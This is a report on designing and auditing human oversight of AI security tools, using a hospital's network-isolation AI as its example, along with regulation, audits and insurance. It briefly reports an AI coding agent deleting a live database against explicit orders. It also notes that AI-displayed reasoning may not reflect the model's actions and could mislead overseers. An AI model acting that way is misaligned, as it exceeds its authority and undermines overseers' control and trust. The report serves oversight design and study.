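If the AI isolates computers at once and a person checks afterwards, correct isolations aren't delayed, but a wrong one harms the hospital, at a total cost of w, before somebody reverses it. If the overseer catches mistakes equally well before and after, and reviews cost the same, approval beforehand is better only when h × p × w exceeds (1 − p) × D. With D at $100, w must exceed $9,800, which is plausible for a machine in an operating theatre but not for an office laptop.

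The overseer may well catch more mistakes by reviewing actions afterwards than by approving them beforehand, because someone whose computer suddenly loses its connection will ring the help desk but would not have known about the proposal to disconnect it. However, no action waits on the review, so unless the overseer checks promptly, a backlog can build up without anyone complaining. The overseer can also wrongly reconnect a computer with an intruder on it because a senior doctor insists.

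### Permission in advance

Review after action is safer if someone has already decided what the AI may do alone. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes that an accountable person set an "action envelope", a class of actions the AI may take without waiting for approval, with limits on each. The organisation must be able to undo these actions quickly enough to tolerate a mistake. All other actions need approval first, and the AI may not take them if they cannot wait. For example, software may automatically isolate a working computer only if somebody has tested a way to restore it automatically. Ghanem gives reasons for this proposal but has not shown that it reduces harm.

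The person who sets the limits has to anticipate situations instead of judging them one at a time. *SecODD* (2026) gives an example in which a security agent's permission did not account for planned maintenance. The agent sees many files being renamed on an important server, which is typical of ransomware, and cuts the server off. But staff are moving the files as part of an approved project, and the isolation interrupts a service that customers use. *SecODD* recommends requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment, reducing the agent's authority when it has no information about planned changes, and suspending its permission after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical equipment.

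Limits on an AI work better when software enforces them than when they are only instructions to the AI. Ghanem recalls a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite an explicit order to change nothing. The company recovered the data from a backup, then separated the agent's working area from live data. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security system with a similar barrier. The system tests proposed responses on a model of the network, blocks irreversible ones until a person approves them, and records which analyst approved them.

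The hospital should also limit which alerts the AI may dismiss, because nobody reports a wrongly closed alert to the help desk. In Canale's tests, language models closed 90% of the false alarms they were given, but also 31–44% of the attacks. Canale then added a fixed rule that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. With that rule, the model closed none of the 25 attacks it still had to judge in three simulated networks, but it closed four in three new ones.

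### Limits on the number of actions

A cap on the number of actions an AI may take guards against repeated faults. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) uses such caps for an AI defending a simulated network. In each run, the AI may respond at most ten times without clear evidence of an attack and restore at most 50 machines. These limits are stress-test settings for the simulator, and a real organisation would have to choose its own.

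The hospital's AI proposes about 33 isolations a day, so the hospital might set the cap at 60 a day. If a faulty update made the AI flag 400 scanners in an hour, the cap would keep 340 of them connected. But if ransomware were spreading through 400 computers, the same cap would stop the AI from isolating the other 340. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to use up the day's isolations. The overseer has little to do until the AI reaches the cap, and then has only minutes to work out whether the cause is a faulty update, real ransomware or an attacker's false alarms.

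### Sending armed police

Unlike disconnecting a hospital computer, an armed police search of students can't be reversed. A school can only call off the police before they arrive, and Kenwood High School had six minutes to do so.

The error rate is also very different. Fewer than 1% of the Baltimore County district's gun alerts required a police response, so p is at least 0.99. If reviewers caught only half of the false alerts, approval would still be worthwhile unless delaying a real alert did about 50 times as much harm as a wrongful armed response, ignoring the reviewers' pay. A two-minute delay during a shooting could easily do that much harm. But not every real alert will involve a shooting in progress, and reviewers should catch far more than half of the false alerts set off by objects such as umbrellas and bags of crisps. The case for approval is therefore stronger here than for office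 laptops, as long as reviewers answer quickly and rarely dismiss a real gun.

A school could start with steps it can reverse, such as asking a staff member to watch the live video, and wait for a reviewer's decision before calling armed police. This fails if the alert also reaches people who might call the police themselves, as it did at Kenwood.

W is also much harder to price here. The boys whom police handcuffed bore most of the harm, so a district that counted only its own expenses would set W too low. Hospitals can make the same mistake if they leave out the harm to a patient whose scan is late.

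### What each kind of rule would allow

A rule that a person must approve each action leaves approval beforehand as the only option. The hospital would have to apply the rule to office computers too, where prior approval loses money in the example. Permitting a class of actions in advance would break the rule unless the regulator accepted one signature for the whole class. California's SB 833 would have allowed periodic review instead, but only where an agency judged prior approval too disruptive.

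If the rule only requires that a person be able to override the system, as Article 14 of the AI Act mostly does, the hospital could use any of these arrangements. It could also let the AI isolate operating theatre equipment without approval, even though approval matters most there.

An outcome rule would leave the choice to the hospital, but its targets would have to cover delay as well as wrong isolations. If the regulator counted only the minutes until containment, the hospital would have a reason to automate everything.

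A management rule would require the hospital to record which isolations are automatic, who set the limits and when staff last tested reconnection. The hospital could then let the AI isolate office computers at once, with review afterwards, and still require approval for clinical machines. An inspector would have to judge whether the hospital had evidence for its values of h and D or had guessed them.

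## How can an auditor test whether oversight works?

The hospital group's log records what the overseer decided about each proposed isolation, but not whether the decision was right. To measure what share of the AI's mistakes the overseer catches, an auditor must either determine independently which proposals were mistakes or plant mistaken proposals. The audit reports and certificates that hospitals and their suppliers usually buy rarely involve either method.

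### Existence, design and operation

Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem when deciding whether to rely on a company's own checks, such as a finance director's monthly review of the figures for errors. The director may review the figures every month but too superficially to notice a serious error, or may have a sound method but skip the review when busy. Auditors therefore look for separate evidence that a check exists, that it is designed well enough and that it worked throughout a period.

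At the hospital, a named overseer and an approval button are evidence that the safeguard exists. To assess its design, the auditor would check whether the overseer can see the maintenance schedule and whether a rejection keeps the computer connected. To judge whether the safeguard worked, the auditor would need evidence from many shifts, including the nights and weekends when somebody else was covering.

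The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, told them in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that a signature on a review is by itself "little or no evidence" that the review works. It also reminded them that they cannot assume a safeguard works just because they found no errors in the accounts. Likewise, a month without complaints about wrong isolations could mean that the hospital's overseer is good or that nobody updated a scanner.

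The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for the audit profession, suggests that auditors examine not only the reviewer's signature but also what steps the reviewer took to investigate anything unusual, what information they used, how often they did the review, and whether they had the competence and authority to do it. Asking managers about these things is not enough.

The PCAOB recommends walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a single transaction from beginning to end, using the same documents and software as the staff. At the hospital, the auditor could pick one isolation proposal from a recent night shift, start with the original alert, open the evidence the overseer saw and trace what happened on the network afterwards. This could expose a timer that approves proposals after 30 seconds, but one case provides very little evidence of how often the overseer catches mistakes.

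The PCAOB's inspectors also found audit firms that had tested some of a company's sites and assumed that the others worked the same way. That assumption could be wrong for a hospital group that has an experienced team at its largest site and a temporary worker covering nights at another.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Technology suppliers often give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's safeguards. A Type 1 report covers the design of the safeguards on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year.

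METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report on the platform that METR, a non-profit, uses to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The accountants concluded that the platform's security safeguards were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025, and would let METR keep its commitments "if its controls operated effectively". They signed the report on December 16, more than four months later. They did not examine Amazon's cloud service, which hosts the platform, although their conclusion assumes that Amazon's safeguards work. A report on a hospital's supplier might similarly leave out the company that provides the supplier's language model.

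ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), on an IT services company, covers both the design and operation of safeguards from August 1, 2024 to July 31, 2025. The hospital would learn more from a report like this, but only about the safeguards the supplier chose to describe. SOC 2 criteria fall into five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy). METR and ANS both had only security examined. If a supplier's description doesn't mention human approval, the accountants have no reason to test it.

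If the description does mention it, they might sample 25 isolations and check that an authorised person approved each one beforehand. Finding all 25 approvals would show that staff followed the procedure. But when only 2% of proposals are wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 60% chance of containing no wrong ones, so the overseer might have had nothing to catch. A report on the supplier also will not usually cover the overseer, who works for the hospital.

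### ISO certificates and European drafts

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its use or development of AI, and it works much like a management rule. A certificate can show that the hospital has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and set up a way to review and improve its arrangements. It does not show that any particular product is safe or that an overseer catches a given share of the product's errors. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly explains that such standards concentrate on an organisation's practices, while the EU's AI Act deals with individual systems. A supplier therefore can't use the certificate alone to prove that its face-matching software meets Article 14.

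Europe is preparing a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft, gives 7 August 2026 as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the deadline for public comments. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard contains requirements and guidance for any sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It should help an auditor examine what the provider built, but the deployer holds much of the evidence about how overseers perform.

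The European standards bodies have shortened their procedure because the AI standards were late. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well, and that comments from the enquiry will then be held for the next version. A weakness pointed out in September could therefore remain in the first edition. Another draft in the series, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), concerns logging. It went out for enquiry in May and could eventually make records from different suppliers easier to compare. Until the final texts appear, a supplier that advertises compliance with the European oversight standard can only be referring to a draft.

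### The hospital's own records

An auditor can learn more from the hospital's records than from a certificate, but all of them can mislead.

| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments | Who was responsible at a given time | The person on the rota was also running the help desk |
| Training | Who attended a course and passed its test | The course used easy examples or an older version of the AI |
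| Authority to stop the system | Who has written permission and a working login | Staff expect trouble from managers if they use it |
| Decision log | What the overseer decided, and when | The software records a timeout as an approval, or several people share a login |
| Response times | Whether the overseer had time to look at the evidence | A long gap was a coffee break, and a short one was an obvious case |
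| Reversals | Which isolations staff undid, and how quickly | Nobody looked for mistakes, or a senior doctor insisted on reconnection |

The auditor can find some of these problems by comparing records. If the rota names one analyst but all the approvals came from another's account, somebody is sharing a login or has swapped shifts. If the log has 40 approvals in the last four minutes of a shift, the overseer was probably clearing a backlog. Records of which evidence the overseer opened before each decision are also useful. The auditor should take the log directly from the system, because a spreadsheet prepared by the hospital may leave out awkward entries.

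The override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer rejects the right proposals, though it is especially tempting to use because it is a single number and easy to calculate. Suppose one reviewer at the hospital rejects only the 20 wrong proposals out of 1,000, and another rejects 20 at random. Both have an override rate of 2%. But on average the random reviewer will stop only 0.4 wrong isolations a month and will leave 19 or 20 computers connected that have intruders on them. In about two months out of three, this reviewer will stop no wrong isolations.

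A regulator that required an override rate of at least 2% would make oversight worse, because an overseer could meet the target by rejecting decisions arbitrarily at the end of the month. The rate is still useful as a warning. If it falls from 2% to zero in the week a new overseer starts, the auditor should find out why.

### Planting known errors

In a seeded test, the auditor writes the test cases and so knows the right answers. Before testing the hospital's overseer, the auditor and the hospital need to agree on what counts as a pass, or they could set the threshold afterward to match the result. They might require the overseer to catch at least 95% of the planted errors and to block no more than 1% of correct isolations.

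The auditor then collects real mistakes by the AI, such as the time it mistook a scanner update for an attack, and changes the names, dates and other details. Another expert works through the cases without seeing the answers, to confirm that the overseer ought to reject each one. The supporting evidence must also be available. If the clue is a planned update, it must appear in the maintenance schedule, or the test would penalise an overseer who looked in the right place.

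Software adds the planted proposals to the ordinary queue at random times on every shift. They look like any other proposal on the screen. The overseers should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not when it runs them or which proposals are planted.

The hospital must also make sure that an approved error has no effect, which it can do with two barriers. First, each planted proposal names a decoy, a computer that appears in the equipment list but does no real work. Second, a filter between the approval screen and the network equipment holds a secret list of the planted proposals. When the overseer approves one, the filter discards the command and returns the usual confirmation. If the filter fails, only the decoy goes offline. The hospital should test both barriers beforehand and check that the filter lets genuine isolations through, since blocking one could leave an intruder connected.

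After each decision, a test coordinator closes the planted case so that nobody wastes time investigating it. The auditor records the decision, the time it took and the evidence the overseer opened, then looks into every miss.

The same method works where the AI isolates computers without human approval. The overseer's screen shows that the AI has isolated a decoy computer by mistake, and the auditor measures how long the overseer takes to reverse the isolation.

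Planted errors are riskier in physical security. A fake gun alert must not reach anybody who might call the police, as the false alert at Kenwood High School did. A school could test its reviewers on a copy of their screen that cannot send messages. Police could test face matching with photos of volunteers, and have the coordinator end each test before an officer goes to stop somebody.

### What airports have learned

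For years, airports have tested screeners with software that inserts fake guns and bombs into X-ray images. A missed fake cannot harm anyone, because it exists only in the image.

Airports also undergo covert tests, in which undercover testers try to carry imitation weapons and explosives through a checkpoint. In June 2015 ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case the metal detector sounded an alarm, but the officer who searched the tester missed a fake explosive taped to the tester's back. In 2017 ABC reported that screeners had failed around 80% of the time in a later round.

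Screeners stopped about 4% of the threats in the 2015 covert tests, whereas screeners at one European airport caught 88% of projected images. The figures come from different countries and different tasks, so they do not show that American screeners were worse. Projected images test whether a screener recognises a threat that is visible on the screen. Undercover testers can exploit weaknesses anywhere in the checkpoint, including a careless search after a correct alarm. An auditor who only planted isolation proposals would likewise learn about only one part of the defence.

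### How many errors to plant

If the overseer catches ten planted errors out of ten, that is fairly weak evidence that the overseer is reliable, because one who catches only 74% of such errors would still catch all ten about 5% of the time.

The hospital needs 59 planted errors, all caught, to support 95% confidence that the overseer catches at least 95% of errors like those in the test. An overseer with a true catch rate of exactly 95% would catch all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, about 4.8%, and a worse overseer would be even less likely to do so. If the overseer misses one, the hospital needs 93 planted errors to support the same claim. Showing a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 planted errors and no misses.

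These numbers are valid only if the overseer's chance of catching one planted error does not depend on whether they caught the others. They also apply only to the people tested. If five overseers share the 59 errors, each sees about 12, and catching all 12 supports only the claim that this person catches at least 78% of errors. The hospital could still make a claim about the team's average catch rate, but it would need almost 300 planted errors to make the 95% claim about each person.

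If the hospital planted all 59 errors in one month, wrong proposals would rise from 2% of the total to about 7.5% (79 of 1,059). As in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, the extra errors would probably make the overseer do better during the test than in an ordinary month. Spreading the errors over a year would add about five a month and raise the share only to 2.5%, but the hospital would have to wait a year for the result, and it may have updated the AI several times by then.

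At the $20 per review used in the earlier example, 59 reviews would cost only $1,180, though writing convincing cases and maintaining the decoys would cost more.

### Counting false rejections as well

An overseer could catch all 59 planted errors by rejecting everything, so the auditor also needs to count the correct proposals the overseer rejects. This takes much less work than checking the approvals. If the overseer catches 16 of the month's 20 wrong proposals and rejects 5% of the 980 correct ones, the auditor has to investigate 65 rejections rather than 935 approvals.

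Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well somebody can tell errors from correct proposals. It assumes that every proposal gives the overseer some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong proposals look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, and the overseer rejects everything beyond a certain point. The sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

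d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct proposals rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. An overseer who catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of correct proposals has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. An overseer who also catches 80% of errors but rejects half of the correct proposals has a d′ of about 0.8. Both stop 16 wrong isolations a month, but the first leaves 49 compromised computers connected and the second leaves 490. An overseer who rejects proposals at random has a d′ of 0, however many they reject.

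An overseer's sensitivity does not determine how suspicious they should be. With the same d′ of 2.5, a more suspicious overseer could catch 95% of errors but would reject about 20% of correct proposals, while a more trusting one could catch about 46% of errors and reject only 0.5% of correct proposals. In the earlier cost example, blocking a correct isolation cost the hospital $20,000, as much as a wrong isolation. The trusting overseer would then save about $186,000 a month by preventing wrong isolations and lose $98,000 by blocking correct ones. The overseer who catches 80% of errors would save $320,000 and lose $980,000.

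This helps an auditor because the two problems have different remedies. Managers can make an overseer more or less suspicious with an instruction, but they can raise d′ only by providing better information, better training or more time.

d′ assumes that impressions of right and wrong proposals vary by the same amount, which may not be true. The formula also fails for a perfect score, because z of 100% is infinite. Analysts usually work around this by counting half an error as missed. An auditor should therefore report the two original rates alongside d′.

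### Errors nobody thought to plant

The result of a seeded test applies only to errors like the planted ones. Auditors mostly plant errors that people have already recognised, which are likely to be easier to spot than those everybody missed. A new version of the AI may make mistakes that no overseer has seen before. A stricter system can also leave behind errors that are harder for people to spot, as Edakoth and colleagues found with face matching.

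The auditor can reduce this problem by asking the provider for recent mistakes at other hospitals, and by having an outside specialist invent cases that the overseers' training did not cover. The auditor can also compare how often the overseer catches planted errors and natural ones. Suppose the overseer catches 57 of 59 planted errors, but later investigations find that they caught only 12 of the month's 20 natural ones. The planted errors were too easy, and the hospital should not use the higher figure.

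The investigators need information that the overseer did not control, such as complaints to the help desk, since a radiographer will notice that a scanner has lost its connection. Where the overseer approves actions beforehand, the auditor could also ask a specialist to examine a sample of isolated computers for signs of a real intruder.

### A second reviewer who can't see the first answer

Another way to find natural errors is to have a second person judge the same proposals without seeing the overseer's decisions. A third person then investigates the cases on which they disagree. A small sample can easily miss the errors. If the overseer approved 935 proposals last month and four of them were wrong, a random sample of 200 approvals has a 38% chance of containing none of the four. The auditor can improve the odds of finding errors by sampling more approvals that involved clinical machines,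 were made very quickly or concerned cases where the AI was unsure.

A full second review also gives a rough estimate of the errors that both people missed. Suppose the overseer caught 16 wrong proposals and the second reviewer, judging all 1,000, caught 15, of which 12 were the same. The second reviewer found 12 of the overseer's 16, or 75%. If the second reviewer also found 75% of all wrong proposals, there were 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 in total. Together the two reviewers found 19, so they both missed one.

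Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. But the method requires the two reviews to be independent. If both reviewers find the same cases confusing, such as blurred faces, they will agree too often, and the estimate of missed errors will be too low.

### Drills and interviews

Planted proposals and second reviews don't cover attacks that the AI never reports. The hospital can test for these by hiring people to imitate an intruder on a decoy computer. The auditor can then see whether the AI raises an alert, whether the overseer understands it and whether the computer goes offline. If the AI raises no alert, the auditor learns whether the staff have any other way to notice the intrusion.

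A drill can also test what happens after a correct decision. A school could warn the local police, block all outgoing calls, stage a false gun alert, and then have a reviewer cancel it. The auditor would check whether each person who received the alert also saw the cancellation, and how soon. At Kenwood, such a drill might have revealed the problem with the enlarged picture before any officers arrived. A hospital should hold some drills at night, when the overseer may be asleep and the only person who can reconnect a machine may be at another site.

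Interviews help to explain the results. An auditor can ask overseers to describe the last proposal they rejected, what they looked at and what their manager said afterwards, rather than asking whether they feel free to reject one. An overseer who can't remember ever rejecting a proposal may be approving everything. The auditor should interview overseers without their manager present and compare their answers with the log. Staff can rehearse for interviews as well as for tests, so their answers can help the auditor decide what to examine more closely but are rarely enough to prove that oversight works.

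### Tests that staff learn to recognise

A seeded test becomes much less useful once the overseers can tell which cases are planted. They might notice that the tests always arrive on a Tuesday, or that nobody has heard of the computers in them. These decoy computers make the test safe but are also the most obvious clue, so the hospital has to give them ordinary names, assign them to real departments and generate some everyday activity on them all year. It should also stop using a case after a few people have seen it, because they may tell their colleagues about it.

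Immediate feedback helps to train airport screeners, but it also teaches them what the fakes look like. For an audit, the hospital could hold back the answers until the end of the test period.

The auditor can check afterwards whether overseers could tell which errors were planted. If they spend three minutes on planted errors and 30 seconds on natural ones, they have probably learned to spot the tests. The auditor can also show them a mixture of past cases and ask which were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the catch rate measures how they behave when they know they are being tested.

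More dangerously, an overseer might mistake a real intrusion for a test and ignore it. The hospital should tell staff to treat every proposal as real, and should never punish anyone for taking a planted one seriously.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor can weaken any of these tests by planting easy errors or leaving out the night shift. The hospital chooses and pays the auditor, and might prefer one who finds nothing wrong. An auditor who also sells advice has a further conflict, because a bad result could reflect badly on that advice. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) is the international standard for organisations that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. According to NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), it bars these organisations from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.

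On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that start to set rules for AI auditors in general. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the selection criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing these organizations.

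*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the agency to consider whether an auditor has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. The company may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor might still go easy on a client in the hope of being rehired. Designated auditors must also send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises their methods and discloses changes in their funding. They may redact security details and trade secrets if they explain why.

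AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct an AI audit covered by the law without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct. An auditor can't take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and can't negotiate for a job with the client while working on the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Licensed accountants, who already have their own regulator, are exempt from some of the requirements.

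Neither law requires the hospital to hire an auditor. Under SB 813, developers and deployers do not have to undergo an audit to use AI in California, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the signing, calls the framework voluntary. SB 813 defines an AI audit as one that assesses the safeguards needed to comply with state law. Since SB 833 failed, a private hospital that tests its overseer on its own initiative may not be having an "AI audit" in this sense.

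The laws specify much more about the auditors than about what they should find. Under an earlier version of California's SB 813, a state commission would have published minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to a State Assembly analysis. The final law has no such commission and relies instead on working groups of engineers, safety experts and others to help identify standards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with more compulsory or expected audits, and that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations. For human oversight, these could include a minimum catch rate and a maximum rate of false rejections.

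Voluntary audits also give a distorted picture of an industry, because the firms most likely to fail have the least reason to order one. In *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA recommended that the federal government not rely entirely on voluntary measures and require some measures according to risk. On that view, a hospital that lets AI disconnect clinical machines would be a stronger candidate for a compulsory audit than an office that uses AI to sort spam.

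### The White House deadline

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under an accord they signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the safeguards work, and an independent board committee to receive the findings.

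Under the safeguards, the companies are supposed to monitor what their most capable models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The companies should also make sure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. The safeguards do not cover how well a hospital's staff supervise a security product built on one of these models.

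The White House has published few details of the audits. Its statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes, commits each company only to forming an internal team and hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety". The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, whatever tests the contract requires. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safeguards, so an auditor hired by the December deadline could spend the first month without a final standard to test against.

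## What proof of oversight do insurers ask for?

No law requires an auditor, but an insurer can refuse to cover the hospital group without better evidence. Insurers have learned to ask for proof of ordinary security settings, but for human oversight of AI they still mostly ask for descriptions, such as a written policy or a list of the AI systems in use. In their public statements in 2026, insurers and brokers say a lot about governance but hardly anything about how many of an AI's mistakes the overseer catches.

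### From application to renewal

Suppose the hospital group applies for cyber insurance in January. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) reports that insurers assess business customers using both a questionnaire about the firm's computers and safeguards and outside information such as security ratings. They examine large firms and risky industries more closely.

The hospital's finance director fills in the questionnaire, writes that a person approves every isolation, and signs a declaration that the answers are true. The insurer can later hold the hospital to that declaration, but it is weak evidence of oversight, because the director may have copied the answer from last year's form or the supplier's brochure. The hospital's security chief is much more likely to know that the AI acts alone at night. Jeremiah Sahlberg of the security consultancy Tevora told Hinton (2026),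 in *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*, that a firm's security chief should typically take part in insurance discussions.

The insurer's software then scans the hospital's systems from the internet and can find problems such as an exposed login page or a server with a known flaw. The scan provides no direct evidence of oversight because it cannot reach the approval screen inside the hospital's network.

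The insurer may then request documents, including the hospital's AI policy, training records and an inventory of its AI systems. A good inventory lists the data each system can reach and where it can take or influence action, according to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), an account of a September report by the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM. If the hospital lists its isolation software as "advisory" but the supplier's manual describes an automatic mode, the underwriter can ask about the discrepancy. Documents mostly show how people intended the system to work when they wrote them.

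Interviews can give insurers a more accurate picture of what happens in practice. Currat and colleagues consider close contact with a complex organisation's staff crucial, because staff know its risks and dependencies best. An underwriter who speaks only to the security chief will probably hear the official procedure, while a night analyst might explain that proposals go through automatically when nobody answers. Currat and colleagues also think assessing a firm's whole attitude to risk works better than relying on lists of controls, but costs more. An insurer might do this for a hospital group but probably not for a dental practice.

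Some insurers also take live data from customers' security tools. If the data included the isolation log, the insurer could find out within days, instead of after a claim, that isolations at 3 a.m. had no named approver. But a feed set up to find missing software updates may not include approvals, so the insurer might have to ask for them. Even then, the feed would show who approved an isolation and when, but not whether they were right to approve it.

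The insurer then sets the price and terms. It could make human approval a condition of the policy. This would give the hospital a reason to continue the practice, but the insurer would learn nothing new until somebody checked whether the hospital was complying.

The insurer asks its questions again at renewal the following January. By then the hospital may have updated the AI, cut the night shift or let the software isolate more kinds of machine. The questions may also be out of date, since attackers' methods are changing faster than renewal forms, according to *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* (San Jose, 2026). An insurer could learn more by asking for the year's totals of isolations, approvals, timeouts and reversals, with nights counted separately.

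### How insurers came to check multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication requires users to give a second proof of identity as well as a password, such as a code from their phone. A criminal who has stolen only the password usually can't get in. Cyber insurers once asked about multi-factor authentication in one yes-or-no question among many. When ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many insurers began to require it and asked separate questions about its use for email, remote access and administrators' accounts. Some also had a senior executive sign a separate statement about it.

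Signed answers could still be wrong, so insurers began to ask for evidence. An adviser quoted in TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about cyber risk insurance issues* calls multi-factor authentication non-negotiable for remote access and for accounts with special privileges. Underwriters now want screenshots of settings, reports from security dashboards or logs, and some want test results or continuous monitoring. Most of TechTarget's sources sell security products or advice, so they benefit if firms believe insurers are strict. But Currat and colleagues, who work for the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, interviewed insurers, brokers and regulators and also describe a move from fixed questionnaires to scans and continuous assessment.

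Multi-factor authentication suits this kind of checking. The hospital's login system can list all 4,000 staff accounts and show that 3,988 have it switched on. The insurer can ask about the other 12, and a tester can try to log in to any account with only a password. The setting normally stays the same until somebody changes it.

The hospital can prove part of its oversight in the same way, because the approval requirement is also a software setting. It could send the insurer a copy of the settings showing that the AI cannot isolate anything until a named person agrees, with no timeout and no exception for nights. This would take little effort, and would have exposed the false statement on the application form.

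But the setting only guarantees that somebody clicks a button. How carefully that person checks can change from one shift to the next. Erin Kenneally makes a similar point in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). She runs DLTASKOP, a company that aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI, and says that standard security controls cannot establish that an authorised AI decision is "accurate, appropriate or within authority". Multi-factor authentication can confirm the overseer's identity, but not that they looked at the evidence.

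Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 329 of them (92%) and would have helped partly in the other 28. The figure rests on her own judgement, and her company gains if insurers want new kinds of evidence. Some of the incidents, such as made-up legal citations, also have little to do with a hospital's network. The 92% is therefore a poor guide to the hospital's own risk, but it suggests that insurers can't simply reuse their old checklist.

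Joani Green of S-RM warns that traditional logs may not be enough to explain an incident involving AI. According to the report with AXA XL, investigators are less able to reach firm conclusions if an organisation kept no record of the AI's instructions, its answers and the tools it used. The hospital's network log might show that the AI disconnected a scanner at 2:14 p.m., but not what the AI told the overseer, who might have approved a sensible-looking proposal based on a false summary.

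The AI's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, points out that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. AIUC recommends relying on records of what the model received, what it did, who approved or overrode it, and what happened next. The hospital's records should include a copy of what the overseer saw on the screen.

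### What insurers and brokers say about human review

Panos Leledakis, founder of the IFA Academy, is one of the more cautious sources in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, an article by Andrews for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Speaking from personal experience, he said insurers are considering whether firms have basic AI policies, control the data their AI uses and train their staff. But he could not confirm that AI governance was a standard or decisive factor in underwriting, and called it "directional rather than formalized". He expected clearer rules to develop over the next one to two years.

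Later reports suggest that the questions are becoming more common. In October 2026, Sahlberg said insurers were asking about guidelines for AI use, inventories of AI systems and how firms evaluate risk. According to the broker Willis, cited in Reinsurance News, some insurers are tying stricter requirements to governance and controls, while others still rely on traditional wordings. *AI and cyber insurance* (2026), by the law firm Bowmans, reports that insurers increasingly require evidence of "human oversight controls", but doesn't quote a form or explain what evidence would satisfy them. The hospital should therefore expect questions about its AI policy and inventory, and perhaps about oversight.

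The more specific advice on human review mostly concerns other kinds of decision. Leledakis had begun to see insurers look for a human in the loop when AI helps write to clients. *AI isn't just a tech issue* (2026), from the insurance broker WTW, advises professional firms to have people validate all output that goes to clients. According to *California's new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI* (Snape, 2026), employment insurance underwriters are giving human oversight higher priority because of California's new limits on automated decisions about workers.

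The insurer Chubb's April 2026 guide, *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, mentions human approval mainly in connection with payment fraud. Criminals can use AI to imitate a director's voice and order a transfer, so an insurer may expect a second employee to approve large payments or someone to call back on a known number. A payment can usually wait an hour for these checks, but an infected computer often has to be isolated sooner.

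According to Snape's *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, the risk-modelling company CyberCube lists three things that insurers are watching when AI agents have access to a firm's systems: how much access the agent has, what safeguards apply before it does something drastic such as deleting data, and whether the firm can see what it is doing. Human approval is one possible safeguard, and a software lock on operating theatre equipment would be another. These three things are a better starting point for the hospital than asking generally whether it has a human in the loop.

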